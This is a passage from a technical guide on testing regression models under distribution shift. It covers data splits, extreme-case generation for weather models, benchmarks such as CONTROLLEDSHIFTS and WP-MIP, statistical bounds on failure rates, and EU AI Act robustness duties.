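Developers should base the pass mark on the decision that the prediction will inform. If customers accept a delay of 15 minutes, the firm might require 90% of rural predictions to be within 15 minutes of the outcome. Developers who set the mark after seeing the results can always find one that their model passes. Testing many models also makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten inadequate models each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.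 Developers should therefore keep one shifted test set unused until they have chosen a model. This set should preferably contain a different shift from the one they used to choose the model, because the error under one shift can be a poor guide to the error under another, as it was for Kolesnikov's ship data.

### Splitting the records by time, place or cluster

The easiest tests use records that the developers already have. In a split by time, they train on data up to 2024, say, and test on 2025. They should leave a gap between the two periods so that a single snowstorm can't appear in both. This test includes real changes in their real proportions, but only those that occurred in the test period. An electricity model that passed a test on data from 2019 could still have failed during the lockdowns of 2020.

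In a split by place, the developers hold out one town at a time. With eight towns, this gives only eight results about new towns, even if each has thousands of deliveries, because deliveries within a town share the same roads and traffic. If the data have no natural groups, the developers can group similar inputs with a clustering algorithm and hold out whole clusters. A held-out cluster may still lie between two others, so the test may only measure interpolation. One warning sign is that a very simple method, such as copying the outcome of the most similar training record, also does well on that cluster.

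These splits test the training procedure rather than the network the firm will use. To test on an unseen town, the developers must train a network without that town's data, but they will usually train the final network on all eight towns. The extra data probably make the final network better on average, but it may behave differently from the tested network on unfamiliar inputs, especially if the training procedure is underspecified.

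### Withholding the extremes

To test extrapolation, developers can withhold the most extreme records. Selecting these records by outcome rather than by input biases the data that remain. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes plus 1.5 minutes per kilometre on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the firm removes every delivery that took more than 60 minutes. A 35-kilometre trip takes 62.5 minutes on average, but the remaining trips of that length average only 56.8. A network that learned the remaining data perfectly would therefore predict 5.7 minutes too low for 35-kilometre trips, even though its training data include them.

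The developers might mistake this error for a failure to extrapolate, although their own split caused it. Removing every trip longer than 33 kilometres avoids the error, because the relation between distance and time stays the same for the remaining trips. Weather data is harder to split this way, because the outcome at one time is the input at the next. Sun and colleagues' cyclone filter caused the same kind of error near its threshold.

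Developers can withhold the most extreme examples from training and test how the model behaves just beyond the boundary this creates. The real boundary is further out, where they have no outcomes to test against. Failure at the artificial boundary is a strong reason for caution at the real one, but success is weaker evidence because the relation between inputs and outcomes may change further out.

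### Damaged inputs, worst cases and random seeds

Tests with damaged inputs should copy faults from the firm's own maintenance log, such as a receiver that records a distance of zero. Random noise alone can greatly understate the effect of a fault that moves many inputs together. A worst-case search looks for the small input change that moves the prediction most. Any harmful change it finds reveals a real weakness, though that change may never occur in practice. The search can also miss harmful changes, and only a mathematical bound, such as a Lipschitz constant, can rule them out.

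Developers should also train several networks that differ only in their random seed and run them all on the shifted tests. For the courier, one such test would halve the recorded fees and leave the durations unchanged, which is realistic because the price doesn't affect the traffic. If some networks do well and others badly, the training procedure is underspecified, and the firm can choose a network that relies on distance. If they all underestimate a 20-kilometre trip by about 12 minutes, the failure is structural, so choosing another seed won't help. The firm should then remove the fee from the inputs or collect data in which the fee varies independently.

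Testing networks trained from only a few seeds can miss a rare fault. If one network in ten learns a harmful shortcut, the chance that none of five networks has learned it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The firm must therefore also test the particular network it intends to use.

### Controlled shifts in vehicle paths

Researchers who predict the paths of vehicles have often tested each new method on a different shift, so their results are hard to compare. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) offers a common procedure that needs no new data because it divides an existing dataset in several ways. One function describes each traffic scene by a chosen property, and another uses that description to decide which scenes to hold out. The team applied the procedure to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, using 70% of the scenes for training,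 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

They created three shifts, each from the point of view of one vehicle:

- **BackgroundAgents** uses labels from people who judged which other road users affect the vehicle. It holds out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, then deletes those road users from the test scenes. The deletion shouldn't change where the vehicle goes.
- **EgoSafeShift** gives each scene a score for how relevant it is to the vehicle's safety and holds out the highest 15%.
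- **Environments** turns each road map into a graph, sorts the graphs into clusters and holds out the clusters that are most distinct from the rest. These turned out to be simple layouts, mostly long straight roads.

A uniform random split serves as a comparison. Navarro and colleagues tested four transformer networks, with 1.5 to 27.2 million weights, and a small naive network that receives only the vehicle's past path, without the map or other traffic. Each network predicts six possible paths. The table gives the distance in metres between the true final position and the nearest of the six predicted final positions, first on validation scenes that resemble the training data and then on the test scenes.

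| Network | Uniform split | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.56 → 10.69 | 11.36 → 12.76 | 10.96 → 11.29 | 8.04 → 7.68 |
| AutoBot | 2.52 → 2.50 | 2.63 → 3.34 | 2.76 → 3.35 | 2.53 → 3.46 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.28 → 4.33 | 4.43 → 5.45 | 3.83 → 4.14 | 3.88 → 4.56 |
| Wayformer | 2.31 → 2.33 | 2.43 → 2.94 | 2.11 → 2.36 | 2.72 → 2.93 |
| MTR | 3.32 → 3.32 | 3.24 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.52 | 3.24 → 3.49 |

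With the uniform split, validation and test errors are nearly the same. Under the three shifts, every transformer's error rises by 8% to 37%.

The naive network's error helps to show whether the transformers did worse because the scenes were harder. In Environments, its error fell by 5% on the held-out roads, so the vehicles' movements there were probably no harder to predict, yet all four transformers got worse. In BackgroundAgents, its error rose by 12%, even though it doesn't take other road users as input and so can't be affected by deleting them. Some of the transformers' rise of 21% to 27% therefore probably comes from the choice of scenes rather than from the deletion. Running the networks on the same scenes without the deletion would show how much.

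### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues summarise the results in two scores because the loss of accuracy alone can be misleading. A weak model may lose little accuracy because it had little to begin with. On EgoSafeShift, the naive network's error rose by only 3%, compared with 11% for Wayformer, but the naive network's predictions were still almost five times as far from the true position as Wayformer's.

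Both scores compare a model's errors with those of a reference. For each of five error measures, they take

√[(reference error / model error on seen scenes) × (reference error / model error on unseen scenes)]

and then average the results over the five measures. For quality, the reference is the naive network on the same scenes. For stability, it is the model's own error under the uniform split. A score above 1 means that the model did better than the reference.

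Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives the following values.

| Network | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Ranking the models by stability nearly reverses their ranking by quality. A developer who chose by stability would pick the naive network, which is the worst at predicting paths. Quality is the better guide for choosing a model, while stability gives some idea of how much to trust a test without a shift.

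Neither score can replace the five measures behind it. One is the collision rate, the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. On the unseen scenes of EgoSafeShift, this rate was 6.6% for Wayformer, 5.3% for the naive network and 3.2% for AutoBot. AutoBot's rate was the lowest even though it had risen by 45% from the seen scenes. Wayformer ranked first in quality, but a developer who cares most about collisions could be wrong to choose it on that basis.

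The stability score can also miss harm caused by a shift. Wayformer scored 1.03 on EgoSafeShift, which suggests that the shift did no harm, but all five of its error measures were higher on unseen scenes than on seen ones. Holding out the most dangerous scenes made the seen scenes easier than those in the uniform split, so lower errors on the seen scenes cancelled out higher errors on the unseen ones.

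Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split and attribute all the differences to the shifts. That goes too far, because networks trained with different random seeds can vary much more on shifted data than on ordinary data. The large differences, such as the one between Wayformer and the naive network, are very unlikely to be due to chance, but AutoBot and MTR could easily switch places in the ranking with another seed. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference model affects the scores, and that their three shifts don't cover everything a vehicle may meet, such as traffic in another country.

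### Manufacturing extremes

When the records contain too few extreme cases, developers can create some. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from ordinary hurricanes and search for small changes that would have turned them into disastrous gray swans, which are extreme events that are plausible but have not yet happened. For example, Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022, and they looked for a version that would have turned west and struck the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

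The search uses NeuralGCM, the hybrid weather model from "Forecasting chaotic systems", and works as follows:

1. Run a forecast from the real state of the atmosphere two days before the target time.
2. Compute a loss with three parts: the gap between the forecast and a very intense storm at the place where Sandy came ashore, the size of the changes to the starting state, and any sudden jump in the first hour of the forecast.
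3. Calculate how each starting value affects the loss, and adjust the values slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The altered Fiona turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy. The same search produced storms of 922 to 936 hPa from four other hurricanes. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane.

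The result depends on how strongly the search penalises large changes to the starting state. With a penalty ten times as strong, Fiona's pressure fell only to 950 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa. The search could also exploit a flaw in the model instead of finding a possible storm. Hakim and Agrawal therefore ran the altered starting state through two finer versions of NeuralGCM, which produced similar storms of 927 and 929 hPa. The agreement is encouraging, but the versions share a design and learned from the same kind of data. None of these tests shows what would happen in a model that resolves the core of a hurricane. The coarse version does not resolve it, and its forecast of the unaltered Fiona was far weaker than the real storm.

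The method also gives no probabilities. Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none resembled the manufactured storm. The air in the trough was about as cold as the coldest balloon measurements for that date in some sixty years. The storm may be possible but extremely unlikely.

A developer could test another forecasting network on such a storm by starting both the network and a detailed physics-based model from the altered state. If the storm intensified in the physics-based model but stayed weak in the network's forecast, the developer would have reason to distrust the network, but not proof that it was wrong, because nobody has observed the true outcome.

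Generated storms have similar limits. StormGen, the rainfall network in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, can supply many versions of one storm for testing a flood model. From one hour of Hurricane Harvey's rain, it generated 64 continuations. Their median rainfall over two bayous north of central Houston was 268 millimetres in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data. The researchers say that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, and that its output needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur. This bias matters less for a stress test, because the developer only wants to know how the flood model responds to such a storm.

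*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner et al., 2025) describes a way to simulate extremes and estimate their probability. The method runs 400 simulations of a summer with a simplified physics-based climate model. At regular intervals, a fast neural network forecasts which simulations are heading for a heatwave. The method copies those simulations and stops some of the others. It then corrects for the copying by giving each copy less weight, as a pollster does with members of an over-represented group.

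With 400 simulations, the method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. Ordinary simulations using the same amount of computation were accurate only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often. Lancelin and colleagues could check this because their climate model needs little enough computation to run 50,000 times. They note that the work doesn't address how well the model's rare events match real ones.

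They also ran 50,000 simulations with the neural network alone. Its forecasts were good enough to pick out promising simulations, but its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. Letting a network generate its own test cases is therefore risky, because the cases may contain the same errors as its predictions.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Sometimes a firm has the new inputs but not the outcomes. The courier might know every address in a new city before making a delivery there. Several methods are meant to predict a model's accuracy from inputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. All 29 are classification problems, 27 with images and two with text, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about regressors.

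One of the better methods finds a confidence threshold on ordinary validation data and takes the share of new inputs with confidence above it as the predicted accuracy. Another predicts accuracy from how often different models agree. Yu and colleagues judged each method by the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracy, and called it effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

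Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial damage such as noise and blur, but none were effective on either of two datasets of wildlife camera photographs from new locations. In a chest X-ray test based on the worst-served group of patients, only one method was effective. Five had correlations below −0.5, so those five tended to rank worse models higher. Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts make models confidently wrong in such groups. The methods did much better in tests on separate categories of pictures without a strong shortcut.

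Even a perfect rank correlation would only help a developer choose between models. It wouldn't show whether the best one meets a pass mark.

A regressor that outputs a single number has no confidence score, but developers can still measure how closely two such networks agree. If the networks' errors around the true conditional mean are independent, each with variance v, the average squared difference between their predictions is 2v. Half of that difference therefore estimates the error that better training could remove. Like an ensemble's uncertainty estimate, this misses any error that the networks share. A small sample of real outcomes from the new city would be more reliable.

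### How many extreme cases are enough

For a regressor, a failure can be any error beyond a stated limit, such as 30 minutes. Suppose the courier's network has no failures on 20 independent days of extreme weather. If its true failure rate on such days is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

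(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A regressor that passes all 20 cases could therefore still fail on up to about one extreme day in seven. With one failure among the 20, that upper limit rises to about 22%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. In general, a limit of p requires roughly 3/p cases without a failure.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 20 days belong to four heatwaves, and the network tends to succeed or fail on a whole heatwave, the effective sample size is closer to four. For a sample of four, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%.

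The sizes of errors carry more information than a count of failures. If all 20 errors were below 5 minutes, the chance of an error above 30 minutes seems much lower than 14%. But this assumes that the errors have no long tail, and 20 cases are too few to check that.

Safety-critical industries aim for failure rates that tests of this kind can't confirm. Lohn lists approximate targets, from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk aircraft systems to one in a billion for the most critical. The least demanding level for cars is one in a million, which by the same formula would take about 3 million hours without a failure to confirm, or 342 years for one vehicle. A thousand vehicles could drive that many hours in about four months, but only in the conditions of those months. Lohn warns that these levels are only a rough guide, since some software standards reject measuring failure rates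 at all.

A system can be more reliable than its parts if they fail independently. Two independent components that each fail once in a hundred uses will both fail about once in ten thousand. Two networks trained on the same records are unlikely to fail independently, because neither was trained on the cases missing from those records.

### Running alongside the existing system

In a parallel run, the new model makes predictions on live data while people continue to act on the old system's output. This can reveal faults that no stored dataset contains, such as late readings, changed units or software that fills in missing values differently. Developers should compare the two systems on the same cases, so that an easy month doesn't make one look better than the other.

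A parallel run rarely includes the events that matter most. A one-year trial has about a 10% chance of including an event that occurs once in ten years on average. Dispatchers also don't act on the network's predictions during the trial. Once they start to plan routes around them, the mix of trips may change, so the firm has to keep measuring errors after deployment.

ECMWF ran its neural network AIFS experimentally from 2023, made it operational in February 2025, and still runs its physics-based model alongside it. Forecasters can therefore compare the two models' forecasts before a dangerous storm, but this helps only if they have some reason to prefer one when the forecasts differ.

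Weather services are also comparing their models in a joint project supported by the World Meteorological Organization and described in *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026). Eleven institutions have contributed forecasts from physics-based models, neural networks and hybrids in which a network steers the large-scale weather of a physics-based model. Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every three days through 2024. The organisers chose that year because the training data of many networks run to 2022, with some further training on later data.

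The design addresses two problems that complicated the dispute over record-breaking weather. The models run both from their own centre's estimate of the atmosphere and from ECMWF's, which helps separate the quality of the model from the quality of its starting data. The organisers also check forecasts against estimates from five centres, so no model gains an advantage from being judged only against its own centre's estimate.

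The first results show why a pass mark should not be based on RMSE alone. Beyond day seven, the network from the China Meteorological Administration had the lowest temperature errors, but it achieved this by smoothing away weather it could not predict. By day ten, its winds had too little energy even in patterns about 8,000 kilometres across. All the networks lacked energy at scales below about 2,000 kilometres. The hybrids from Canada and Britain had slightly larger temperature errors than the networks that guided them, partly because the hybrids kept realistic local variation. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore treat a competitive RMSE as necessary but not sufficient.

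WP-MIP is so far a weaker test of extremes. Work on extremes is still being planned, a single year contains few rare events, and the archive has no ensemble forecasts. An extra set of daily forecasts will provide more tropical cyclones. The project aims to produce guidance for weather services but doesn't itself decide which models are fit for use.

### What rules and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. Paragraph 4 adds that these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. These duties cover a fault such as the broken receiver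 more clearly than they cover the 300-kilometre trip.

The terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" let developers choose which shifts to test, which tests to use and what counts as a pass. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which may eventually narrow that choice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, calls for reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, but it is advice from a research institute, not law.

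The duties don't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the AI Omnibus amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that these uses include employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk systems built into products already covered by safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Many regressors will never be high-risk under the Act. A model used only to estimate parcel arrival times for customers probably isn't, but one that a delivery firm uses to judge its drivers might be, because Annex III includes employment.

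ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series that describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its second part covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated region. Developers have to choose the region and the limits themselves. Such a proof is stronger than a failed search for a harmful change, but it does not cover inputs outside the region, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

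The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for evidence about unfamiliar inputs. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA expects developers to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, test the model under adverse conditions and monitor whether inputs stay inside the domain. A good score on a random test split would therefore not be enough for a regressor in an aircraft. Most of this evidence concerns behaviour inside the domain and at its edges, and the aircraft needs another way to fly safely when inputs fall outside it.
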